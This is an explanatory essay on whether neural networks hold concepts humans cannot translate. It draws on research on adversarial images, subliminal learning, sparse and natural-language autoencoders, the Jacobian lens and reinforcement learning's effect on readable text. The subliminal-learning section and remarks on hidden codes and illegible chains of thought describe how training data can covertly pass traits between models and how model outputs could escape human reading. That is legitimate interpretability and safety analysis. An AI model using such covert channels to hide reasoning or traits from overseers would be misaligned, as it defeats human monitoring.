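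*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) showed that volunteers could reach that last, near-universal figure while agreeing with the machine on few pictures. A volunteer who guesses will match about one picture in 48, so anyone who matched two counted as better than chance. By this measure, 45 per cent of volunteers guessing at random would agree with the machine. None of the 335 volunteers in the two experiments with 48 labels matched it on even half of the pictures.

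Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated the average agreement. They also ran their own experiment with ten of the pictures, using wrong labels that also resembled each picture. For example, one picture that the network called a volcano contained a fluorescent orange curve, and the volunteers had to choose between a volcano, a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

| Task | Chance | Average agreement |
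|---|---|---|
| Abstract pictures, machine's label or a random one | 50% | 74% |
| Abstract pictures, machine's first or second choice | 50% | 62% |
| Abstract pictures, 48 labels | 2% | 10% |
| Pictures like television static, match one of eight to a label | 12.5% | 29% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine choices | 11% | 16% |
| Abstract pictures, four labels that all fit (Dujmović and colleagues) | 25% | 28.5% |

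The volunteers were probably guessing from colour and shape. Those clues easily rule out a random label, but they barely help when every label fits them. The network gave its answer with over 99 per cent confidence even when it could choose from all the similar labels, so it was using something the volunteers missed.

Scores on the television static improved with practice. People may have been learning to read it, but they saw the same eight pictures on every trial, so they may also have improved by ruling out the ones they had already used.

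In the panda photograph, unlike in these pictures, the change covers the whole image and is too faint to see. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in it. They point out that such changes are often too small to alter any pixel on a normal screen, so they would not reach the viewer's eyes.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested changes that are faint but do show up on a screen. In one experiment, volunteers saw two copies of the same photograph, for example of an omelette. The researchers had altered one copy to make networks more likely to classify it as a cat, and the other as a truck. Volunteers took as long as they liked to answer a question such as which omelette looked more like a cat.

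When no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255, people agreed with the networks' choice of copy on 52 per cent of trials, where guessing would give 50. A network that had played no part in making the pictures agreed on 85.3 per cent. The human effect was tiny, with the average volunteer only about a fifth of a standard deviation above chance, but it appeared reliably among nearly 400 people and grew with larger changes. People also tended to pick the other copy of the same pair when the researchers asked about the truck instead of the cat.

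So human vision responds slightly to some of the patterns that networks rely on, which makes it harder to describe those patterns as the perceptions of an alien mind. This doesn't mean that people can understand the patterns, since someone who picks the right omelette 52 times in a hundred could not explain what a network detects in it.

### Made-up words and scrambled instructions

In 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 seemed to have a private language. Signs and subtitles in its pictures came out as gibberish, and Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, used this gibberish as prompts. They asked for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, and the picture contained "Vicootes" and "Apoploe vesrreaitais". The prompt "Vicootes" by itself produced pictures of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. They suggested that the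 farmers were talking about birds interfering with their vegetables.

The words also sometimes worked in combination. "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" seemed to mean bugs, and a prompt that described "Apoploe vesrreaitais" eating them sometimes produced images of birds eating bugs.

Daras and Dimakis acknowledged that the phrase for bugs produced bugs in only about half of the pictures, and that most of the others showed different animals. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" sometimes produced flying insects instead of birds. Much of the gibberish led to random pictures, and they had to experiment a lot to find phrases that worked. This selection matters because DALL-E 2 drew something for any description, so if you try enough nonsense, some of it will produce birds several times in a row by chance.

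*DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some critics on Twitter attributed the whole finding to chance. Another critic proposed that the words work because of their fragments. DALL-E 2 split unfamiliar words into pieces, and pieces such as "apo" and "plo" may be common in the Latin names of birds. Swifts, for example, belong to the family Apodidae, and weavers to the Ploceidae. The fragments of the phrase for bugs might have appeared with bugs half the time and with other animals the rest.

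The fragment theory fits the mixed results better than a hidden language does, because a word for birds in a real vocabulary would not sometimes mean flying insects. It is also compatible with Daras and Dimakis's suspicion that the part of the system that processes descriptions turns "Apoploe vesrreaitais" into numbers close to those for "bird". A good test would be to build new nonsense words from pieces of bird names and see whether they also produce images of birds.

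If the theory is right, the words have content, unlike "SolidGoldMagikarp", which the model had barely learned to use. But that content comes from the names zoologists gave the birds, and a person who knows some Latin names could learn to guess it.

Scrambled text seems to work in a similar way. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) describes a search method that turns an ordinary instruction into an equivalent string that looks like nonsense to people. The researchers replaced all the instructions in LIMA, a small set of high-quality training examples, with such strings. They trained three models on the result and used a standard benchmark to compare each model's answers with those of a copy trained on the original instructions. Training on the nonsense strings did almost no harm. Llama-3-8B won 49.78 per cent of its comparisons, Gemma-2-9B 47.13 per cent and Llama-3-70B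 52.22 per cent.

These models come from two different developers, which suggests that the strings don't depend on the weights of one model. But a result near 50 per cent doesn't by itself prove that the models understood the strings, because the examples contained well-written answers, and a model can learn a lot about answering well from those alone. To rule this out, you need to know how much worse a model does when its instructions are random strings.

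These strings are less mysterious given the researchers' account of how models process them. The models mostly ignore the irrelevant tokens, combine the relevant ones and infer the rest from context. An invented example might scatter "capital" and "Peru" among brackets, bits of code and unrelated words. A person would find that unpleasant to read but could work out the question once somebody explained how to read it. If all such strings work this way, they are ordinary language obscured by irrelevant tokens.

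### Number lists that pass on a preference

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case that doesn't fit this pattern, which they called *subliminal learning*. They instructed a language model to love cats and think about them all the time, then had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They threw out any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and trained a second copy of the model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. The second copy became more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reply that begins "Purrfect!"

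The numbers probably don't contain a code for cats. Any capable model could learn such a code, but Cloud and colleagues found that the preference mostly failed to pass between models with different starting weights.

A toy network with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this could happen. Both weights start at zero. The network's tendency to write certain digits is *a + b*, and its tendency to mention cats is *b*. Raising *b* to 1 in a copy of the network, the teacher, raises both tendencies to 1. The original network, the student, is then trained to match only the teacher's digits. The two weights contribute equally to the digits, so gradient descent raises them equally and stops when each is 0.5. The student's tendency to mention cats is now half the teacher's, although its training never involved cats.

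Suppose a different network has the same tendency to write the digits, *a + b*, but its tendency to name cats is *a − b*. Training on the same digits again raises both weights to 0.5, but the tendency to name cats stays at zero. The digits were the same in both cases, but only the first network shared the teacher's link between digits and cats.

The same reasoning works for networks of any size, at least for small changes. Call the teacher's change in weights δ, and let *J* be the table of how much each output changes when each weight does. The student's outputs then differ from the teacher's by about *J*δ. If training reduces the squared difference, one small step changes the student's weights by a multiple of *JᵀJ*δ. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, we multiply the two changes together:

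δ · JᵀJδ = |Jδ|²

Because a square can't be negative, imitating the teacher's numbers never moves the student's weights in the opposite direction from the teacher's, and usually moves them closer to the teacher's. This result requires both models to start from the same weights, and it doesn't show whether the student will get close enough to start naming cats. It applies to the cat experiment only by analogy, because the teacher's preference there comes from an instruction rather than a change in its weights.

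The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues studied models trained with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The *rank* of the addition sets how many independent directions it can use. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats passed on best at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. A preference for dolphins didn't pass on at any rank. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead. Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't reveal how its service trains them, so outsiders can't tell whether those results also depend on LoRA.

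The effect also depends on the text around the question. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers from a model that favoured wolves, placing a line before the numbers that told Qwen it was ChatGPT. When tested with the same line, Qwen named the wolf in 97.9 per cent of its answers, up from 8.9 per cent before training. When tested with its usual line, which says it is Qwen, the trained model named the wolf in only 0.9 per cent. In another test, they used the usual line in both training and testing. Most of the effect disappeared when they switched off the trained addition only at the word "Qwen".

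Simon Schrodi and colleagues found which numbers matter by comparing what the teacher and the student would predict at each position in the lists. When they left the positions where the two disagreed out of the training, the student did not pick up the preference. A person can't identify these positions from the list alone, because they depend on what the student would have written there. A computer can find them using the weights, but the digits still wouldn't name an animal.

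Subliminal learning therefore falls between the possibilities in the first section. The lists are unlike filler in that the particular numbers matter, since ordinary random numbers would not pass on the preference. But the lists contain nothing for a reader to translate. Human limits don't explain this either, because a very capable AI model with different starting weights would mostly learn nothing about cats from the same lists. The way to find out what a list does is to train a copy of the original model on it and ask the copy for its favourite animal.

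## Translating what happens inside a network

The lists that pass on a love of cats make sense only together with one model's weights. To explain what such weights do, researchers have to work out which operations the weights carry out and what the activations represent. Researchers have done this for only fragments of large models, but they have fully decoded at least one small network.

### A network that adds on a clock

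In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to do modular addition. It received two numbers from 0 to 112 and had to give their sum, minus 113 if the sum was 113 or more. People do the same kind of addition on a 12-hour clock when they work out that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

The network's weights looked random. Nanda and colleagues then applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a list of numbers down into waves, and found that the weights that take in the two numbers consist mostly of a few waves. A wave repeats, and so does a position on a circle. The network had learned to give each number an angle and to add the angles. On a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°, the method works like this:

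1. 9 becomes 270°, and 5 becomes 150°.
2. The angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn of 360° plus 60°.
3. 60° is 2 o'clock.

The network actually holds the cosine and sine of each angle, which together give the position of the tip of the clock's hand. It combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

For 9 and 5 this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°. To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate *c* by cos(a + b − c). The right answer scores 1 and all others score less. But on a clock with 113 numbers, the right answer's neighbours score 0.998, almost as much. The network therefore adds up the scores from several clocks that run at different speeds, so that a wrong answer that scores close to 1 on one clock scores lower on another.

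Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by removing parts of the network's computation. The network could no longer add without the few important waves, but it could still add when they removed everything else.

Without the explanation, signals inside this network would look very strange. If one of the clocks turns 35 times while the numbers run from 0 to 113, a signal tied to the top of that clock is strongest at about 0, 3, 6, 10, 13, 16, 19, 23 and 26. Anyone can learn to read this signal in a few minutes, but somebody who had only that list might dismiss it as noise or take it for a category that humans don't have.

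The explanation doesn't fit every network that learned the same task. Later in 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some use a different method, which they called the pizza algorithm. Such a network takes the point halfway between the two hands instead of adding their angles. For 9 and 5 that point lies towards 7 o'clock. The numbers 3 and 11 also make 2, and their halfway point lies towards 1 o'clock. Every pair that makes 2 has its halfway point on the line through 1 and 7, so the network can work out the sum from that line. This fails for 4 and 10 because their halfway point is the centre of the clock, where all the lines cross. The network then has to rely on its other clocks.

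Small changes to the design or the starting weights could determine which method a network learned, and some networks ran both at once. A correct explanation of one network can therefore be wrong for another that gives the same answers. People can understand both methods, and they can tell them apart because a network that uses the pizza method should give less confident answers when the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other.

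### Sparse autoencoders and what they leave out

Nanda and colleagues knew that their network was adding. Nobody can describe what a language model does so briefly, although parts of the model can look familiar. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles, and use those circles to calculate, for example, which day comes four days after Tuesday.

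The sparse autoencoder is the most common tool for finding such structure without knowing what to look for. It is a second, simpler network designed to undo superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. It might turn an activation of 4,000 numbers into a list of a million, nearly all zero, and then rebuild the activation from the few non-zero entries. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps the number of non-zero entries low. Each entry in the list is a candidate feature, which researchers label by looking at the texts where its value is highest. Anthropic found the Golden Gate pattern this way.

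The autoencoders never rebuild an activation perfectly. In that work, which Anthropic published in 2024, they recovered at least 65 per cent of the variance in Claude's activations (how much the activations differ from their average), so up to 35 per cent was missing.

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million entries on GPT-4's activations, then ran GPT-4 on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the part the autoencoder failed to rebuild does affect what GPT-4 writes.

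The remainder may still be translatable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are rarely active and that each corresponds to a direction. Anything that doesn't fit those assumptions may end up in the remainder, even if it would be easy to understand. For example, the circle of weekdays is one simple idea, but describing it takes two directions.

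Sparse autoencoders can also find features that seem interpretable in a network that has learned nothing. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained them on language models with random weights, and an automated test rated the features about as interpretable as those of trained models. This is probably because the text itself has structure. A random network still produces similar activations each time the same word appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. The random networks' features were mostly simple ones of this kind, while the trained networks had more abstract ones, but the usual scores didn't show the difference.

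People also find meaning where there is none. Suppose a reader looks at ten randomly chosen snippets of text and might notice any of a thousand properties, such as being about travel or containing a number. If each property is true of half of all snippets, on average about one of the thousand will be true of all ten by chance. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a related illusion in the language model BERT. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly seemed to share one clear theme, but when the researchers used a different collection of text, the same neuron seemed to represent a different theme.

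Even a correct label may describe something the network doesn't use. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, illustrate this with block letters thrown into a pond. With the right equipment, you might work out from the ripples what word the letters spelled, but that wouldn't mean the pond represents the word. To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal. They can run a model on "The capital of France is", save its activations, and copy one part of them into a run on "The capital of Germany is". If the model now answers "Paris", that part carries information the model uses.

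### Turning activations into sentences

A label of a few words can't express much. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere began to translate whole activations into paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. As Anthropic explains, nobody knows in advance what an activation encodes, so nobody can mark the description directly. The researchers mark the rebuilt activation instead:

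score = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

The score is 0 if the second copy always predicts the average activation and 1 if it reconstructs every activation perfectly. Initial training of both copies on Claude's summaries of the text the model was processing gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8. By this measure, the second copy still fails to reconstruct 20 to 40 per cent of the variance.

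Two copies of a model that train together could develop a private code and hide it in ordinary sentences. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French before giving them to the second copy. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the sentences.

Many of the claims in these descriptions are nevertheless false. Given a text about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Such errors were common and didn't become rarer with training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred over several tokens. False details can persist because the second copy may be able to rebuild most of the activation from the theme alone.

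The best evidence for the method comes from predictions that the researchers could check against other evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was persistently treating Russian as the user's real first language long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers guessed that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but forgotten to translate the answers, and they found such examples in the training data.

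The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's output changed. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse and the carrots with cheese, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half of the time, the model no longer ended the poem with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. In another test, a prompt asked for an odd number but showed that even numbers would earn a reward. After the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit contained no number for it to copy.

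These edits can't show whether the untranslated 20 to 40 per cent matters, because the researchers added the difference to the original activation, which left the untranslated part in place. The score can't show it either, because variance measures size, not importance. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers, one varying between −10 and 10 and the other between −1 and 1. A description that captures only the first explains about 99 per cent of the variance, even if the model's answer depends entirely on the second. A direct test would be to run the model on the rebuilt activations, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

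### The words a model is ready to say

Real models also contain small signals that matter a great deal. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of an activation that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it ever does. For each layer, they calculated how a slight change in the activations would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

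J = E[ ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer) ]

Here *h* stands for the activations and E for the average. Mathematicians call a table of such effects a Jacobian, so the researchers named their method the Jacobian lens. With *J* they can turn any activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each score roughly measures how strongly the activation inclines the model to use that token now or later. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words.

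In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. The model wrote only the sentence, but when it was partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in the space of activations. The researchers call everything that can be built by adding up a few of these directions, usually no more than 25 at a time, the J-space. It never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. For single concepts, such as a particular sport, typically only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the model's representation lay inside the J-space.

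To compare the two parts, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category and name it. Before it answered, they replaced its choice with another. For example, they replaced soccer with rugby. They made the swap using different parts of the concept, scaled to the same strength, and counted how often the new item was among the model's five most likely answers.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five answers |
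|---|---|
| The directions from the lens | 88% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside it | 5% |
| The part outside it, with the J-space held fixed | 0% |

About a fifteenth of a concept's variance therefore determines the model's report of what it was thinking of. With the J-space suppressed, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic says that recalling simple facts and using correct grammar don't involve the J-space either. So the untranslated 90 per cent or more of the activation does affect behaviour, and most of a model's routine work seems to depend on it.

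But much of that 90 per cent may be ordinary. Its size reflects the limits of the lens at least as much as the nature of the model. In one experiment, the model had to continue a passage where the grammar called for an adjective. It wrote "unacceptable", which is an adjective, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the question asked for the part of speech. The model had used this familiar concept in both cases, and the lens had missed it in the first. The lens also covers only ideas that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

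### Alien concepts

The remainders show that translation is incomplete, but whether it could ever be complete depends on what counts as untranslatable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi start with two sets, the concepts that a machine can understand and the concepts that humans can. Some machine concepts are outside the human set at first but enter it through effort, good explanations or translation. The chess ideas that grandmasters partly learned from AlphaZero would be examples. Machine concepts that remain untranslatable are called alien concepts.

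If a model relied heavily on alien concepts, much of the research described above would be hopeless. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore state the opposite assumption as the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that humans can understand everything that matters to the behaviour of certain intelligences, given enough time and aids such as good explanations and external memory. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. The principle covers only intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", a term they leave for others to define. They present the principle as a conjecture and don't argue for it.

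The idea has a parallel in computer science, where any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it has enough time and memory. The physicist David Deutsch has argued that people are universal explainers in a similar sense. But imitating a machine is much easier than understanding it. A person could repeat every multiplication in a network without knowing what any of them was for. Nobody has shown that understanding works like computing, so the comparison doesn't yet support the idea.

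The weak form also needs a way to measure "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest the share of variance explained as one example, but the experiments on the J-space suggest that this is a poor choice. By that measure, researchers who understood only the 93 per cent of a concept outside the J-space would have understood nearly all of it, but they would have missed the part that controls what the model reports.

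### Counting distinctions that nobody could describe

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, take the pessimistic possibility more seriously. They call all the distinctions that a model represents and uses M, and the ones that people can adequately relate to human concepts H. What is left is X:

X = M \ H

Pierucci and colleagues call the members of X *xeno-representations*. The definition is looser than that of an alien concept, because it requires only that no adequate human concept is available. They say they don't want to declare anything permanently unknowable. People may later develop an adequate concept, so a xeno-representation could be something they have not yet understood.

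Their formal argument is meant to show how little of a model's inner space people can describe. It goes as follows:

1. Scientists describe things with finite strings of symbols, whether in English, mathematics or code. You can list all such strings in order, shortest first, so there are only as many of them as there are whole numbers.
2. A distinction divides a model's possible states into two groups. Any set of states defines one, for example all the states in which the model is processing the word "Paris".
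3. By a theorem of the mathematician Georg Cantor, a set always has more subsets than members. If a model has infinitely many possible states, the sets of states outnumber the whole numbers.
4. So there are distinctions between states that no finite description can pick out.

The proof is correct, but it isn't specific to neural networks. It applies equally to an idealised thermometer that can show any temperature.

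Real networks store each number with limited precision, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, so they have finitely many states. Every distinction between states therefore has a finite description, even if it is only a complete list of the states included, and the problem is the description's length. The same is true of forty light switches, which have about 1.1 trillion possible settings. Specifying an arbitrary set of these settings takes one bit per setting, or 1.1 trillion bits, enough to fill about 275,000 novels. Almost none of these sets has a much shorter description, so nearly every possible distinction between settings has a description too long for anyone to read, even though nobody thinks the switches have concepts.

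The infinite version has a further weakness. A trained network is a finite file, so any distinction it draws between its states can be described by that file and a note of which signal to look at. No such network could therefore use a distinction that has no finite description. A finite description may still be impossible to understand, as a trillion weights are, but the proof concerns only what people can specify.

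Pierucci and colleagues largely concede the point. They write that most possible distinctions are arbitrary cuts or noise that the model never uses, and that it is an empirical question whether trained models use any distinctions beyond human concepts. They also cite theorems that networks can approximate a very wide range of functions. Those theorems concern what networks could compute. In practice, random networks favour simple functions, and language models learn from human text.

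### Looking for a candidate

They propose three criteria for a candidate xeno-representation:

- Researchers can find the same internal structure again and again in a defined set of contexts.
- Changing it changes the model's later computation or its behaviour.
- Attempts to say what it means give weak or unstable answers, while the structure itself stays the same.

The second criterion excludes the ripples in the pond. It is hard to meet, because a feature can match a readable property of the input and still have little effect on what the model does. Pierucci and colleagues note that Menon and colleagues found such features with sparse autoencoders. Researchers must also compare each change with an equally large change in a random direction, since almost any big disturbance will alter a model's output.

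The third criterion depends on how good the available methods are. The network that adds on a clock could have met all three criteria before anyone tried a Fourier transform on it, even though the explanation turned out to be school trigonometry. Its signals were stable, the network needed them, and a list such as 0, 3, 6, 10 and 13 has no obvious label.

Some structures pass the three criteria without representing anything. In 2024 Mingjie Sun and colleagues described a handful of activations in language models that can be 100,000 times larger than the others. Setting them to zero ruins the model. But they stay almost constant across inputs, so they can't carry information about the input, and they seem to act as a fixed adjustment that the network relies on. Millière and Buckner list a condition that rules them out. A signal represents something only if it can also misrepresent it, by being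 active when the thing is absent, and a signal that never changes can't do that. Pierucci and colleagues' own definition of a representation also requires the signal to vary with something, so anyone who applies the three criteria should also apply that definition.

The paper reports no candidate that meets the criteria. Its examples, such as the "syntactic braid" and the "xenofold", are hypothetical. At least one, the "echoid", doesn't fit the definition, because it makes distant words more likely to share a certain letter, and by the paper's own account people can describe this odd behaviour completely. Other examples lie between familiar ideas, such as the point halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. That point exists in a model's space, but Pierucci and colleagues accept that it is of interest only if the model does something systematic with it, and nobody has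 shown that a model does.

Their argument is stronger when they ask why researchers keep finding familiar concepts. They compare this to Enrico Fermi's question of why we see no aliens in such a large universe. They answer that most methods can find only what people already have words for. To train a program that detects deception in a model's activations, you need examples that somebody has labelled as deceptive. Researchers often judge sparse autoencoders by whether people can label the features. The two methods of 2026 share this bias. The Jacobian lens can only return words from the vocabulary, and natural language autoencoders begin by imitating summaries in ordinary English. Repeatedly finding familiar concepts is therefore weak evidence that models contain nothing else.

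That isn't evidence that networks contain something else, though, and the bias can also work in the other direction. A researcher looking for alien concepts can easily conclude that a signal is unreadable when the tool for reading it is poor. Davidson asked what grounds we could have for calling something a language if we could translate none of it. Pierucci and colleagues can answer that a stable effect on behaviour is good enough grounds for calling something a representation. It is harder to justify calling it a concept, because you would expect any working part of a machine to have a stable effect on behaviour.

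The obvious place to search is the remainder, the part of an activation that a natural language autoencoder fails to rebuild. Researchers could remove it and check whether the model gets worse at a particular task. If it does, they could look for structure in the remainder across thousands of inputs, then try to teach people to predict its effects. The addition network suggests that they should try some unfamiliar mathematics before giving up.

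## How reinforcement learning narrows what a model does

Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write any text that leads to a right answer, even if nobody can read it. Some researchers still expect language models' writing to stay readable, because the models first learned from human text and later training changes them only slightly. AlphaZero, by contrast, learned chess from its own games rather than starting from human play.

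### The objective and its optimum

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, describe the common training methods as variants of one objective. It adds up the average reward and subtracts a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of the starting model:

objective = E[r(y)] − β · E[log(p(y) / p₀(y))]

Here *y* is a complete text and *r(y)* is its reward. The starting model writes that text with probability p₀(y), and the trained model with probability p(y). E is the average over texts the trained model writes, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

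At the best possible *p*, moving a little probability from one text to another gains nothing. That requires r(y) − β · log(p(y) / p₀(y)) to be the same for every text, and solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. So the ideal result of training is the old distribution, with each text's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward.

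Suppose that a model can respond to a problem in three ways. It writes readable text with the correct answer with probability 0.200, readable text with a wrong answer with probability 0.799, and gibberish that ends in the correct answer with probability 0.001. Correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and β is 0.25. The factor for a correct answer is then e⁴, or about 54.6, and for a wrong answer it is 1:

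- Readable and correct: 0.200 × 54.6 = 10.92
- Readable and wrong: 0.799 × 1 = 0.799
- Gibberish and correct: 0.001 × 54.6 = 0.055

Dividing each by the total of 11.77 gives 0.927, 0.068 and 0.005. Gibberish becomes almost five times as common because it gets the same reward as any other correct text. But readable correct text becomes more common by the same factor, so it is still 200 times as common as gibberish.

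The model's ratio of readable to unreadable correct text came from pretraining on human writing, not from the reward. A model that started reinforcement learning with equal amounts of both would have ended with equal amounts too.

### What the reward pays for

Outcome-based reinforcement learning works like the example, since only the result counts. Developers also train models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the model earns more for the kind they prefer. Hardly anyone prefers gibberish, so under this kind of reward the third response would earn 0 instead of 1:

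| Response | Before training | After outcome-based training | After training on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable, correct | 0.200 | 0.927 | 0.932 |
| Readable, wrong | 0.799 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Gibberish, correct | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.00009 |

Readable correct text is now about 11,000 times as common as gibberish. Training on preferences therefore favours legible text, but only in the part that the judges see. If they see only the final answer, the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone could read the chain of thought.

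### Weak penalties and missing ones

With a β of 0.25, a text's probability can grow by at most a factor of 55. Developers often use a much smaller β. In the experiments that trained 13 numbers, Morris and colleagues set β to 0.001 for the harder maths problems and used no KL penalty for the school problems.

At 0.001, the penalty gives little protection if gibberish has even a slight advantage. Suppose gibberish gets 0.01 more reward than readable text, perhaps because it is shorter and the developers penalise length. The formula then multiplies its relative frequency by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Gibberish that was 200 times rarer than readable correct text would become about 110 times more common. Real training usually stops long before it reaches this optimum.

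Several recent recipes drop the KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues give DAPO (2025) as an example. Meta also dropped it for its Code World Model, a 32-billion-weight model for programming, and *CWM* (2025) reports that the team found it unnecessary. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with the penalty, but the model still mixed languages, so the penalty doesn't guarantee readable text.

If β is zero, the objective no longer favors one correct text over another, so where the model ends up depends on where it starts and on chance. Two things still limit how far it moves. The model has to produce a text before that text can be rewarded, and most recipes, including DAPO and Meta's, use *clipping*, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. In Meta's version, training stops rewarding further increases in a token's probability once it reaches 1.25 times what it was when the model wrote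 the text. But clipping compares the model with a recent version of itself rather than the original, so ten such increases in a row would make a rare token about nine times as likely.

### How many weights change

The weights give a second reason to expect small changes. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the published weights of ten models before and after training, covering seven reinforcement learning algorithms. Only about 5 to 30 per cent of the weights had changed. In R1-Zero, 14 per cent had changed after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict example answers token by token, changed 85 to 94 per cent.

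Much of this evidence isn't about models that learn by trying problems, because four of the seven algorithms learn from fixed collections of preferred and rejected answers. But R1-Zero did learn by trying problems, and it showed the same pattern.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, allowing only the weights that had changed the first time to change again. The new models matched the first ones in 94.0 and 90.5 per cent of their weights and did at least as well on the tests. Much of this match is expected, because the models shared most of those weights before training began. The researchers think the main reason so few weights change is that the model learns from text much like what it already writes. The KL penalty made little difference to how many weights changed.

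Part of the effect comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012. If training adds 0.00005 to it, the stored value stays the same. Using a stricter test for whether a stored weight had changed, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left between 36 and 92 per cent of weights unchanged, depending on the model. When they raised the learning rate enough for tiny changes to be stored, most of the weights that had appeared inactive changed.

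Rounding can't be the whole explanation, because the training software keeps a more precise copy in which small changes add up. Zhu and colleagues propose a "three-gate" theory:

1. Each update uses text that the model has just written, so it can shift the model's output probabilities only slightly, even without an explicit KL penalty.
2. The structure left by pretraining steers the change away from each weight matrix's principal directions, the ones that account for most of what the matrix does.
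3. Rounding hides the smallest changes.

To test the second gate, they rotated parts of a network without changing its outputs. Training then no longer favoured the same weights, as you would expect if the pretrained structure had been guiding it. They also compared five models that different groups had trained from the same starting model, using different data and algorithms. In a typical matrix, about 58 per cent of the weights that changed in either of two models changed in both, compared with about 43 per cent expected by chance.

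The 13 numbers change far more than 13 weights, although the result seems to fit the picture of a small adjustment. Each number scales a fixed random pattern that is added to weight matrices throughout the network, and training adjusts only the scale. The patterns also lie within the two strongest directions of each matrix, the kind that Zhu and colleagues say reinforcement learning avoids. Useful changes are evidently possible outside the places where training usually makes them.

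The size of the gain on school maths problems depends on how you measure the starting point. In a second set-up, Morris and colleagues' model started at 88.2 per cent instead of 76 and reached 91.8. The gains on harder problems are more convincing. On a set of 30 competition problems, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 3.3 to 16.0 per cent, and training all 7.6 billion weights instead raised it to 20.0.

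Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a different style, such as writing longer solutions. They tested only maths. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, and the researchers mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

### Small changes in weights, large changes in text

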